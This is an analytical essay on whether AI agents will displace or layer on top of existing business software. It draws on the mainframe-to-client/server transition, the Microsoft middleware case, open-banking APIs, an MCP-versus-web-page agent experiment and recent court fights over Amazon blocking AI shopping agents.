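The two forecasts first differ on whether new computing platforms have historically removed old ones. A platform is a base of compatible hardware and software on which people build programs. The best-documented contest began around 1989, when networks of small machines started to challenge the mainframe, a large central computer that many people share. Nearly every big American organisation then ran its payroll, accounts or reservations on mainframes.

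Mainframes were powerful, but people disliked using them. Clerks needed training to operate the terminals, and only the firm's computing department could change a program. A manager who wanted to know which salespeople were behind a bad month in one region might wait a long time for an answer. Client/server computing was meant to fix this by splitting each program in two. Each user's PC, the client, would handle the screens and simple analysis, while shared servers would keep the databases and process transactions. In the late 1980s technologists expected large firms to switch fairly quickly.

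### What 12,545 mainframe sites did

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996) tested that expectation in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, using annual surveys of business computing to follow 12,545 American sites from the end of 1988 to the end of 1994. Every site had a mainframe in 1989, and the sites made up close to 60% of the country's large computing users. Most were the data centres of big companies, government bodies or universities.

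Bresnahan and Greenstein dated each site's switch to client/server by its hardware. They could not rely on surveys asking whether a site had switched, because nobody agreed on what "client/server" meant. A site started the switch when it added server-class machines beyond those it already had, and finished when it retired its last mainframe. Some small machines only directed traffic for a mainframe or ran a single factory process, so the economists counted starts twice, once with all small machines in the computing department and once with only those running a broad mix of software.

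By the end of 1994, 60% of the sites had started by the loose count and 42% by the strict one. Only 1,857 sites, or 15%, had retired their last mainframe. Another 2,549 had dropped out of the surveys, some because they had closed or moved their computing elsewhere, so a few more may have retired theirs without being counted. The most common arrangement in 1994 was a mainframe and servers side by side.

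Total mainframe capacity kept growing throughout, though yearly expansion at sites that already had mainframes fell from about 30% of total capacity in the mid-1980s to about 15% by the mid-1990s. Until 1994, sites closed their last mainframes no faster than they had in the past. Most sites put new applications on servers and left the old ones alone, which saved them from buying a bigger mainframe. A firm that keeps its ledger and gives each new task to an agent is doing much the same.

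Mainframe makers' sales, profits and market value fell sharply in the early 1990s, long before their customers left. Very few sites had moved any large application by then. *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) traced the fall to buyers who kept their mainframes but put off expanding them until they could see how the new technology turned out. A fall in a vendor's share price, such as the one at software companies in February 2026, is therefore poor evidence that customers are about to retire its products, though it may still be a good forecast of the vendor's income.

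Switching was also expensive. A careful site ran the old and new systems together until it trusted the new one (dual systems operation), which could mean paying twice for many months for systems that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded from a statistical model that these overlaps were getting shorter. In their raw counts, however, long exchanges became more common. Among sites that exchanged mainframe capacity for servers, the exchange took more than one year in 84 of 357 cases in 1988–90 and in 165 of 332 cases in 1992–94, so the claim that switching was getting easier is one of the weaker ones in the paper.

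### Why the switch was slow

Several explanations were in circulation, and each predicted that different sites would move last. The economists could therefore test them by comparing sites.

| Explanation | Prediction | What the sites did |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with the most to gain move first | Complex sites switch early | Complex sites switched late |
| Servers are small computers for small users | Large sites switch last | Size made no clear difference |
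| Computing departments obstruct change | Sites with much home-written software start and finish late | Complex ones started late but finished no later |
| Vendors lock customers in | Sites that rely on the mainframe maker's software start and finish late | They started late but finished no later |
| Software for the new platform is scarce | Sites that use niche products finish late | They did |
| Co-invention is costly | Sites whose computers shape the most jobs start and finish late | They did |

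Surveys of computer hardware don't record co-invention, the work users must do to reorganise around a technology, so Bresnahan and Greenstein inferred it from the programs that each site's computing manager named as important, about thirty per site. Sites with scientific software, such as weather simulations, were at the low end, because a scientist can move a simulation to a faster machine without changing anyone's job. Sites that used complex database and communications tools to write their own programs were at the high end. These were often places like banks with cash-machine networks, where the computer system determined what staff did and what customers could do.

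A site where a quarter of the programs were scientific got its first server about 13% sooner than a similar site with only basic system software. The gap was more than 25% between the scientific site and one that ran standard business applications or wrote its own complex programs. Industries followed the same pattern. Oil, chemical and instrument companies started and finished early, while banks, insurers and state and local governments started and finished late. The slow industries held roughly 45% of the sites and the fast ones about 20%.

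Banks and insurers probably had the most to gain from better systems. They moved last but had few useful examples to copy, because the early movers were largely engineers. An oil company's experience of moving its geological models was little help to a bank that had to reorganize its branches' daily work.

In complex sites, a typical increase in the share of home-written software lengthened the wait for a first server by 10% to 15% but had no measurable effect on how soon the site retired its last mainframe. Bresnahan and Greenstein concluded that sites with a lot of home-written software were slow because they had unusual programs to rewrite, and that the work went ahead once their programmers had learned how. Many people at the time blamed computing departments for blocking change to protect their own expertise, but if that were true, these sites should have kept their mainframes longest.

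The evidence on vendor lock-in is similar. Sites that depended on software from the maker of their mainframe started moving to servers later but did not finish later. Sites were slower to finish when they relied on software from independent companies that ran on only one make of mainframe. IBM and its rivals had enough customers to justify rewriting their main products for servers. A small company with a niche product often could not justify the expense, so its customers had to stay on the mainframe or find other software. The finding rests on the 15% of sites that had finished by 1994, so it is weak evidence about the most reluctant users, who may well have been the most locked in.

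Two economists published comments with the paper. David Brownstone accepted that co-invention mattered but pointed out that its costs were real, so it was sensible for a firm to wait, especially if it expected switching to get cheaper. Kenneth Flamm, who was more sceptical, argued that PCs and workstations had been taking work from mainframes throughout the 1980s in departments outside the data centre, which the surveys largely missed. A company that closed its own mainframe and rented time on someone else's would also appear to have switched. Because the paper had no direct measure of complexity and no price data, Flamm thought its explanation of why banks were slower to switch than engineers was plausible but did not follow from the data alone.

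Flamm's criticism weakens the explanation more than the pattern, since the order in which sites moved is the same however one interprets it. A bigger problem for the present question is that the sample contained only sites that already had a mainframe in 1989. It therefore leaves out companies that bypassed mainframes entirely, such as one founded in 1991 that bought servers instead.

### Indirect entry

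Small computers were not built to replace mainframes. In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) describe their route into the mainframe market as *indirect entry*. A newcomer first builds a platform among users whom the established one serves badly or not at all. It enters the established platform's market only later, when it has its own customers, programs and money.

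People first used PCs for work that no mainframe was doing. One person could write a letter or work out a budget on a PC, and small businesses that would never have bought a large computer could afford one. Newcomers could also develop products quickly. Steve Wozniak designed the first Apple computer in weeks, and Dan Bricklin designed the first spreadsheet, VisiCalc, in a few months. The PC did replace time-sharing, in which many people used slices of one large computer, and the minicomputers (mid-sized machines) that some offices kept for word processing. Neither use was important to the makers of large computers, so they had little reason to compete for them. By the mid-1980s several minicomputer makers, including Wang and Data General, were in financial trouble, while IBM's mainframe business looked secure.

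Small computers began to take over mainframe work when networks joined them together. According to Bresnahan and Greenstein, no workstation or PC could do a mainframe's job before 1989. Networks changed that by dividing the job among several machines. PCs already sat on people's desks and people knew how to use them, so servers needed to supply only the shared database. IBM could have built such a platform. It had missed an earlier market for mid-sized business computers in a similar way, and Bresnahan and Greenstein list several possible reasons without choosing between them. IBM's managers may not have seen the market coming, may have been content to be a strong second, or may have wanted to protect sales of IBM's own smaller machines.

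If agents follow this route, their first gains should come in work that no existing system does, such as applying rules that span several databases. To take over the work of existing systems later, they would need something that did for them what networks did for PCs. One candidate is the information that agents collect as they work. An agent that handles a firm's suppliers for three years will have a record of disputes, promises and explanations that the accounting system has no fields for. If staff began to consult that record before the ledger, and then to correct it first when the two disagreed, it would be starting to replace the ledger as the firm's system of record. Nobody has yet shown this happening on any scale.

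### Mainframes in 2026

Most published figures on mainframe use come from companies that sell mainframes or sell ways to leave them. IBM, for example, reports in *What is a mainframe?* that 43 of the world's 50 largest banks use them. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), a financial-industry research firm, has a less direct stake. It interviewed 15 technology executives at banks in North America and Europe between December 2025 and February 2026. Of those who gave a figure, 92% said that more than half of their bank's core applications, such as deposits and payments, still depended on mainframes. 71% did not expect AI to challenge the mainframe's place.

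According to Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can't take down the mainframe*, 27% of the 15 executives planned to modernise their old applications while staying on the mainframe, and 20% planned only to maintain them. Another 13% planned to move everything off, and a further 13% planned to phase out the platform. Since 13% of this group is two people, the exact shares mean little. Executives at the largest banks preferred to move about 5% of their applications a year, which would take twenty years. They pointed out that a bank can install a new mainframe over a long weekend without changing its programs, whereas moving to the cloud often means rewriting them. A new bank has no such programs and can start in the cloud.

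Public agencies are slower still. *Information Technology* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. They were 23 to 60 years old. Two belonged to the Treasury and ran on COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and on assembly code, which few programmers still know. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of the ten systems on a similar GAO list from 2019. GAO chose the worst cases, and not all of them are mainframes, but they show how long an institution can keep a system that its auditors want it to retire.

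The records on the surviving mainframes, and the rules for changing them, have outlasted the terminals that staff once used to reach them. Staff no longer need those terminals because a PC can imitate one and other software can read what would have appeared on its screen. The banks Crisil Coalition Greenwich interviewed are also considering APIs that would let newer programs reach the old applications.

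### How a layer on top of Windows threatened it

Windows began as a layer on top of MS-DOS, an operating system that Microsoft released in 1981 and that people controlled by typing commands. The first version of Windows, shipped in 1985, let people click on icons while MS-DOS did the work underneath. Over the next decade Windows took on more of that work, and with Windows 95 Microsoft sold a single integrated system. The layer had displaced the system beneath it in about ten years, with little resistance because Microsoft owned both.

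Ten years later Microsoft had reason to fear the same thing from outsiders. In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued it for abusing a monopoly. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999), Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found that developers wrote programs for Windows APIs because most PC users had Windows, and that people bought Windows because it had the most programs. This circle, which the court called the applications barrier to entry, kept out even good rival operating systems.

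Netscape's Navigator, the first widely popular commercial web browser, offered a way around the barrier, as did Java, a set of programming tools from Sun Microsystems. Both ran on Windows, and both offered developers APIs of their own. Software of this kind is called middleware. The threat would have worked in stages:

1. People install a browser because it makes their Windows PC more useful.
2. With so many browsers installed, developers start writing programs for the browser's APIs and stop using those of Windows.
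3. Those programs then run on any computer that has the browser.
4. A buyer can choose any operating system without losing programs, so Windows no longer has a special claim on the buyer.

A browser can make Windows replaceable without anyone having to remove it. A computer still needs an operating system to manage its memory and its printer, but any competent one will do. In its case against Microsoft, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that this made a browser more dangerous than a rival operating system, because it could spread as a complement to Windows without first having to beat it. Microsoft accepted, in a passage the department quoted, that successful middleware such as a browser could turn the operating system into "a fungible commodity".

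People at Microsoft saw the danger early. In an August 1995 e-mail, Chris Jones wrote that the company could never lose its position to "a full frontal assault" and that the real threat came from "solutions like Java". A marketing report from June 1996 warned that Netscape's platform would "abstract the Win32 API", meaning it would come between developers and Windows. The government chose these documents to win its case, but they record what Microsoft's staff thought before anyone had sued.

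The judge did not find that the threat had come true. In 1999 no middleware offered enough APIs for developers to write full-featured office programs with it alone, and he expected that to take several years. He did find, in the words of the legal publisher FindLaw, that Microsoft had used its monopoly power "to diminish the market share" of Navigator. A layer is vulnerable to this kind of treatment because it depends on the system beneath it for technical information and often reaches its users through the same computer makers and shops.

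Office software eventually moved into the browser, which is how most people now use SaaS. Someone who does the accounts in a browser tab can do them on a Mac as easily as on a Windows PC. Windows still runs most office computers, but what people do on them depends much less on Windows.

An accounting vendor whose customers all work through agents could end up in Windows's position, keeping its customers for years but losing the power to charge much more than its rivals. A new layer can leave the software beneath it in place indefinitely and still take most of its value. The vendor's best defence is control of the interfaces the layer needs, which Microsoft also had.

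### Phones and PCs

Judge Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia also considered whether handheld computers and "smart" telephones would replace the PC. He found that people who used a PC only for e-mail, addresses, browsing and games might soon manage without one. But he expected this group to remain small, and he expected most buyers of the new devices to own a PC as well.

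That forecast was fair for PCs already in use. Manufacturers now ship more than a billion smartphones a year, against well over 200 million PCs. PC shipments peaked around 2011, four years after the first iPhone, then fell by more than a quarter before recovering for a while as people worked from home during the pandemic. People can keep buying PCs while using them for less, and their time has shifted to phones more than shipments have. Phones account for roughly half of the world's web browsing, and most messaging has moved to them.

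The court did not consider people who had never owned a PC. Many of them, especially in poorer countries, first went online with a phone and never bought a computer. In richer countries, people moved simple tasks to their phones but kept using PCs for work that needs a keyboard and a large screen. A manager may now approve the $48,000 invoice on a phone, but the clerk who enters it probably uses a PC, and both change the same record in the same accounting system.

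### What went and what stayed

| Case | Displaced | Kept | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client/server and the mainframe, from 1989 | Terminals, and most of the growth in mainframe capacity | Core records and transaction programs, especially in banks | 15% of sites had finished by 1994; many large banks have not finished after 37 years |
| The PC and larger computers, from the late 1970s | Time-sharing and dedicated word processors | Mainframes in data centres | About ten years before networked small machines entered the data centre |
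| Windows and MS-DOS, from 1985 | Typed commands, then MS-DOS as a separate system | Most programs written for MS-DOS | About ten years |
| The browser and Windows, from 1994 | The need to write office programs for Windows | Windows as the system that runs the PC | Windows is still there after 32 years |
| Smartphones and the PC, from 2007 | Much browsing, messaging and casual use | Office work | PCs still sell in large numbers after 19 years |

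The cases favour layering for periods of ten or twenty years, at least among users who already had the old system, but they are weaker evidence for it over longer periods. Bresnahan and Greenstein open their 1994 paper with older examples of the same slow start, such as steamships competing with sailing ships and diesel locomotives with steam ones. In each, buyers kept ordering the old technology long after the new one appeared. Sailing ships now carry almost no freight, and railways have almost entirely given up steam. The mainframe's 37-year survival could still turn out to be a slow displacement.

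### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Agents can do some of the co-invention that people had to do themselves when firms moved to servers. For example, home-written programs delayed complex sites in the 1990s, but an agent can read old code, explain what it does and draft a replacement. The niche software that held up the last stage of the switch should also be less of an obstacle, since a small vendor can afford to rewrite its product if agents write most of the code. According to domain-b's *The mainframe moment*, IBM's shares fell sharply after Anthropic claimed that its coding tools could greatly shorten the work of understanding and updating old systems. IBM, which sells mainframes, replied that translated code is only the starting point, because a firm must also decide what the program will run on and how it will handle the load.

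Budgets from the mainframe era suggest that programming took no more than a third of a project's cost. Yet Bresnahan and Greenstein, working with the economist Harumi Ito, found that sites behaved as though about four-fifths of the cost was unrecoverable. Sites expanded readily but were very reluctant to cut back. The economists attributed the difference mainly to money and effort spent on changing how the business worked, which computing budgets did not list. If they were right, making programming free would still leave most of the unrecoverable cost.

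Agents might also reduce the work of running two systems at once. Where a clerk in 1993 had to enter every payment twice, an agent could enter it in both ledgers and list any differences. This works well when the new system is an ordinary program. When the new system is itself an agent, a clean six-month trial is weaker evidence, because the agent may handle the same invoice differently next time and its supplier may replace the underlying model.

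Another difference favours the old systems, because an agent can make them easier to use without a rebuild. Firms wanted to leave the mainframe largely because it was hard to use, and client/server computing gave them better screens only if they rebuilt the application. With an agent, a sales manager who has had a bad month can ask about it, and the agent queries the old database and replies in a sentence. Once that works, firms lose one of their main reasons to replace the database, and the users who complained most about it may stop noticing it.

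Because agents keep improving, firms planning a full replacement also have more reason to wait. Brownstone made this point about servers, whose software was getting better every year. Models improve every month, so a firm that rebuilds its ledger around today's agents may regret not having waited for next year's. Adding an agent on top of the old ledger is a much smaller commitment, because the firm can replace the agent and keep the ledger.

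## Screen scraping, software robots, APIs and agents: how long an outside layer lasts

Forecasts of layering depend on an agent being able to keep working through the software beneath it. That is a fairly safe assumption when one organisation owns both layers, as a bank did when it put PCs in front of its own mainframe. But an agent often works through software that belongs to a different company, which may change the software without considering the agent or try to block it. Earlier outside layers faced both problems, yet some have run for decades.

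### Reading a terminal's screen

*Screen scraping* means reading data from a system, or acting on it, through the screens it shows to people. An IBM terminal of the 1980s typically displayed 24 rows of 80 characters. A clerk filled in marked fields and pressed Enter to send them. When offices replaced terminals with PCs, each PC ran a program that imitated a terminal, and other programs could operate the imitation. To look up a debt, a program might type the customer's number at row 5, column 20, press Enter, wait for the next screen and copy the ten characters starting at row 12, column 34.

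Screen scraping required no change to the mainframe, which received the same signals it would have got from a clerk typing very fast. For a firm with an old program that everyone was afraid to alter, it was often the only affordable way to give staff a modern screen.

Screen scraping relied on every field staying in the same place. If a mainframe programmer added a line for the purchase-order number, everything below it moved down one row and the scraping program copied the wrong line. The program would probably stop if that line held text, but if it held another amount, the program could carry on and report the wrong debt. A clerk would have read the label and noticed. Scraping programs lasted partly because old mainframe screens seldom changed, and partly because the people who changed them worked for the same employer and could warn the scraper's programmers.

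### Software robots in the office

Robotic process automation (RPA) applies the same idea to ordinary office programs. An RPA robot is a script with a user account. Given the $48,000 invoice, it could open the accounting package, find the "Amount" box by its internal name, type the figure and click the button that sends the invoice for approval. Because the robot finds the box by name, not position, it can still work when the box moves. It fails if the vendor renames the box, adds a pop-up message or splits one page into two, and vendors of web-based software change their pages often. It also can't handle a case its author left out, such as an invoice in a foreign currency.

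In the best-known field studies, London School of Economics researchers interviewed managers at companies that had adopted RPA. By 2015 the British phone company Telefónica O2 had more than 160 robots doing 15 kinds of work, such as swapping customers' SIM cards, and handling 400,000 to 500,000 transactions a month. The researchers put the three-year return at over 650%. Xchanging, which did back-office work for insurers and others, had 27 robots handling about 120,000 cases a month, with typical savings of 30% per process. Both companies were successful customers of the same vendor, Blue Prism, and the studies had no comparison group of similar companies without robots.

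The failure figures are less reliable. The consulting firm EY wrote in 2016 that it had seen 30% to 50% of first RPA projects fail, but it did not publish the cases behind the estimate. In a Deloitte survey of more than 400 organisations from about the same period, only 3% had deployed at least 50 robots. Both firms sell help with such projects. It seems that robots paid well for companies with huge numbers of identical transactions, stable screens and staff to repair the scripts, and that most companies did not see such returns.

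Software vendors mostly tolerated the robots, because each robot normally used a paid account and a customer who had automated the typing in one program had a new reason not to switch to another. But the German vendor SAP claimed more than £54 million from the drinks company Diageo, which had built ordering and sales tools on Salesforce that exchanged data with its main business system, made by SAP. In 2017 the High Court in London held that people using those tools were also using SAP's software indirectly, and that Diageo needed SAP licences for them. The following year SAP began offering customers the option of paying by the number of documents, such as invoices, that outside software creates in an SAP system. The same pricing can apply unchanged to an agent that enters invoices.

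### Bank data: from passwords to APIs

Data aggregators built a much larger outside layer on banks, often without the banks' agreement. A customer who wanted a budgeting app to show their spending at three banks gave the app their username and password for each one. An aggregator such as Plaid then logged in as the customer and collected the transactions. American Banker's *How data sharing could change under CFPB's proposed new rules* compares this to copying and pasting the transactions into another app.

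Anyone who holds a customer's password can see transactions and may also be able to move money. Banks also had trouble telling an aggregator from a customer or a thief. In 2015 several large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase, temporarily restricted aggregators' logins, and their own customers' apps stopped updating. Shutting out the aggregators permanently would have upset many of a bank's customers.

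In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive, which member states had to apply from 2018, required banks to let licensed firms read a customer's payment account and start payments from it if the customer agreed. Banks could not insist on a contract first or charge for the basic service. Under technical standards that took effect in September 2019, a bank could either build an API for these firms or let them use its customers' web pages, as long as they identified themselves. A bank that built an API generally had to keep the web pages open to these firms as a fallback unless its regulator judged the API good enough, which gave banks a reason to build APIs that worked.

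The United States moved later and has not finished. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives people a right to their financial records but left the details to regulators. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule, complaining that the terms on which banks shared data varied greatly. Its director, Rohit Chopra, wanted people to have "the power to walk away from bad service". According to Paul, Weiss' *CFPB Proposes Open Banking Rule*, the proposal required a separate interface for developers so that banks could not comply by letting aggregators scrape their web pages. But the proposal never used the term "screen scraping", so it was unclear whether the CFPB meant to ban the practice.

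The CFPB adopted the final rule in October 2024. The law firm Orrick (2025) notes that it would have made banks supply the data in a standard format by deadlines from April 2026 to April 2030, depending on their size. Banks sued at once. A court put the rule on hold, and in August 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, reopened it (DLA Piper, *CFPB Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, 2025).

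Banks and aggregators largely agree that APIs should replace scraping. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes the head of the American Bankers Association calling scraping a "dangerous practice" that should end for good. Plaid's *Submission on CFPB ANPR* asks the CFPB to push banks towards reliable APIs, which would reduce scraping without cutting off customers' access.

Banks and financial-technology companies disagree about who should pay for access to customers' data. Bloomberg Law's *Small Banks, Credit Unions Oppose CFPB Ban on Customer Data Fees* (2023) reports that banks generally shared data without charge that year, but that smaller lenders objected that they would have to buy new products from suppliers such as Fiserv to comply with a proposed federal rule. The final 2024 rule generally prohibited fees. With that rule in doubt, JPMorgan announced charges for access to its customers'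 data and made a deal with Plaid. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan Data Fees Take Center Stage in Open Banking Battle* (2025) found banks and financial-technology companies drawing opposite conclusions from the same fees. Defenders of the fees argued that they let the market set the value of the service and helped to pay for its upkeep.

In early August 2026 the CFPB sent a rewritten open banking proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The bureau had not yet published the text. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* relays a law firm's report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge for data requests beyond a free allowance. Most of the other obligations, such as building the interfaces, will probably survive in some form, according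 to Consumer Finance Monitor.

APIs made this layer safer and more reliable, but they also gave banks more control over it. To stop scraping, a bank had to distinguish aggregators from its own customers, and it could get this wrong. With an API, the bank knows who is making each request and can count the requests and charge for them. European law limits how banks can use that control, while in the United States aggregators have had to negotiate.

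### Three routes into a program

An AI agent can use all the routes that earlier software used. If it operates the screen, it looks at a page (as a picture or through the page's underlying structure), picks an action such as clicking "New invoice", and looks again. Because it looks for the amount owed rather than the characters at row 12, it would usually still work after the extra line that broke the scraping program.

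With an API, the system's owner publishes the requests the system will accept. To enter an invoice, a program sends the supplier, amount and date in a fixed format, and the system either accepts them or returns an error. A programmer normally has to write code for each API, because every owner designs its own.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) packages such requests so that a model can use them without that step. The system's owner runs an MCP server, a program that gives any connecting agent a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it needs. The agent's model chooses a tool from the list and fills in the inputs. The server carries out the request, often by calling the system's ordinary API, and returns the result. A shared standard also means people have fewer connections to build. Connecting ten kinds of agent to twenty systems would take 200 connectors if each pair needed its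 own, but only 30 pieces of software if each agent and each system supported MCP.

Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. IDC's *The Agent Takeover* (2026) puts downloads at about 100,000 in the first month and 22 million a month soon after OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. Automated systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the figures are better evidence of the standard's spread among developers than of how much work agents do through it.

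Wang and colleagues argue that a screen leaves out much that people can infer from context but agents may get wrong. An interface designed for agents should state what each request changes and how it can fail. If they are right, agents should do better through an API than through a screen, and one experiment has tested this directly.

### What an experiment with four shops found

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops with a total of 4,421 product offers. They gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor, finding the cheapest console of a certain kind, or putting a product in the cart and checking out. Each type of agent ran on four 2025 models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

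One type of agent clicked through the shops' web pages as a customer would. It read the structure of each page without screenshots, because adding them had lowered scores in an earlier test. A second used an MCP server at each shop. A third used NLWeb, which builds on MCP by having every shop answer plain-language questions and return the results in one shared format. The fourth searched an index that the researchers had made by copying every page in advance, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and used special functions to fill a cart and pay.

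The researchers counted a search as complete only if the agent returned exactly the right set of offers. They also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for partial success by combining *precision*, the share of returned offers that were right, with *recall*, the share of right offers that the agent returned:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If there were six correct offers and an agent returned four offers, three of them correct, its precision would be 0.75, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.6.

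| Route | Tasks completed | F1 | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 57% | 0.67 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |
| Index of copied pages (RAG) | 68% | 0.77 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |

The web-page agent finished only slightly fewer tasks than the MCP agent, but it cost nearly twice as much and took almost five times as long. It averaged 23 steps per task, and the model had to read a new page in most of them. Dividing cost by completion rate gives about $0.91 per completed task through web pages, $0.44 through MCP and $0.16 through NLWeb.

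The advantage of the other routes also depended on the task. When the request fully specified the product, the web-page agent had an F1 score of 0.77 and the others scored at least 0.90. When the request was vague, such as one for a compact keyboard suited to remote work, the web-page agent scored 0.63 and the MCP agent 0.59. The choice of model sometimes mattered more than the route. On the 15 cart and checkout tasks, GPT-4.1 completed all 15 through web pages, while the newer GPT-5 completed ten through web pages and 14 through MCP.

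Even with MCP, each shop had its own function names and result format, and the agent had to work out what they meant. With GPT-4.1, the MCP agent included 199 wrong offers in its answers, compared with 60 for the agent that used the copied pages.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones operate screens far better. OSWorld is a standard test of everyday tasks on an ordinary computer. In the original 2024 study, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By March 2026, leading models had passed the human score on a corrected version of the test. Having to work through a screen is therefore no longer much of a barrier for short tasks if the software's owner doesn't object, though the extra steps still take time and cost money.

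The experiment also assumed that shops cooperate fully, offering every interface, never redesigning a page and never turning an agent away. In practice, an agent can still use the pages of a company that has no API, but it can use MCP and NLWeb only where the owner has built them. Copying a shop's pages in advance doesn't require its help, but buying from it does. Operating the screen is the slow and expensive method, and agents fall back on it when the owner doesn't want them there.

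### When the owner refuses

An early court test involved Bidder's Edge, a website that let people search many auction sites at once. eBay let it copy listings for a trial period in 1999, but the two failed to agree on a licence. Bidder's Edge resumed copying, eBay blocked its internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge evaded the block by sending its requests through other computers. It was making about 100,000 requests a day, around 1.5% of all those eBay received.

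In May 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop scraping eBay's site. The judge relied on trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and treated eBay's servers as that property. The scraping put only a small load on the servers, but he reasoned that if he allowed it, other companies would do the same and together could slow or damage the system. Bidder's Edge closed in 2001. In 2003, in a different case, California's Supreme Court held that such a claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system, which made the argument harder to use against light traffic.

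Owners then turned to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which penalises access to a computer without authorisation. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied it to Power Ventures, a company that collected people's Facebook content in one place. Its users had agreed to this, but the court held that the company broke the law by continuing after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. On that reasoning, a user's permission is not enough once the owner has refused access.

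Amazon made the same argument against an AI agent in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity compared this to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the assistant does much more than display pages, and that Perplexity had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper.

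According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney relied on the Power Ventures case on March 9, 2026, when she barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on August 4.

The main question in the appeal was who had "accessed" Amazon's computers, and the judges decided that it was the user. They described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not consider this entering Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. Cooley's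 *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection.

That protection is narrow because the judges limited their holding to hacking law and to the facts before them, and a footnote left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The ruling also seems to depend on where the software runs. An agent that signs in to a shop from its maker's own servers, as the bank aggregators did, looks more like Power Ventures.

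An earlier dispute suggests that winning on hacking law may do little to protect a scraper. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the CFAA. But in 2022 a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

Amazon has since moved the same way. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the appeals court let its ruling stand on September 10, 2026. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling depends on a particular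 account of what those servers do.

Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, without waiting for a court to rule. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove its store from the assistant, and Meta declined. Shoppers who had sent Muse to Amazon then saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking conditions the shoppers had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

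Websites usually turn away automated visitors with a file called robots.txt, which lists them by name and asks them to keep out of certain pages. Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Meta's agent Muse gave no name for Amazon to list. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

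Amazon, which has shopping assistants of its own, compared Muse to food-delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. Perplexity had argued that the suit against it was about protecting Amazon's advertising and upselling. They could both be right, since a shop can have good reasons to object to an outside company storing its customers' passwords and also lose money when customers skip its pages.

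The August ruling removed one legal threat, but it does not require Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still block them. Customers who use an agent anyway may be the ones at legal risk, because they accepted Amazon's conditions. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog carries McCarthy's article, comments that aggressive contract terms could make ordinary browsing legally risky for people who don't check the terms of every site they visit. Goldman also asks why the law should not support an owner that has stated its wishes so clearly, and expects no easy answer.

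### How business software vendors set limits

Vendors of business software rarely block a paying customer outright, but they can change the terms of their APIs. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns, stopped outside programs from copying messages in bulk and storing them. The change hurt companies such as Glean, which build a searchable index of a firm's documents and messages. Agents could still look up messages through Slack's own search, so Slack kept control of the data.

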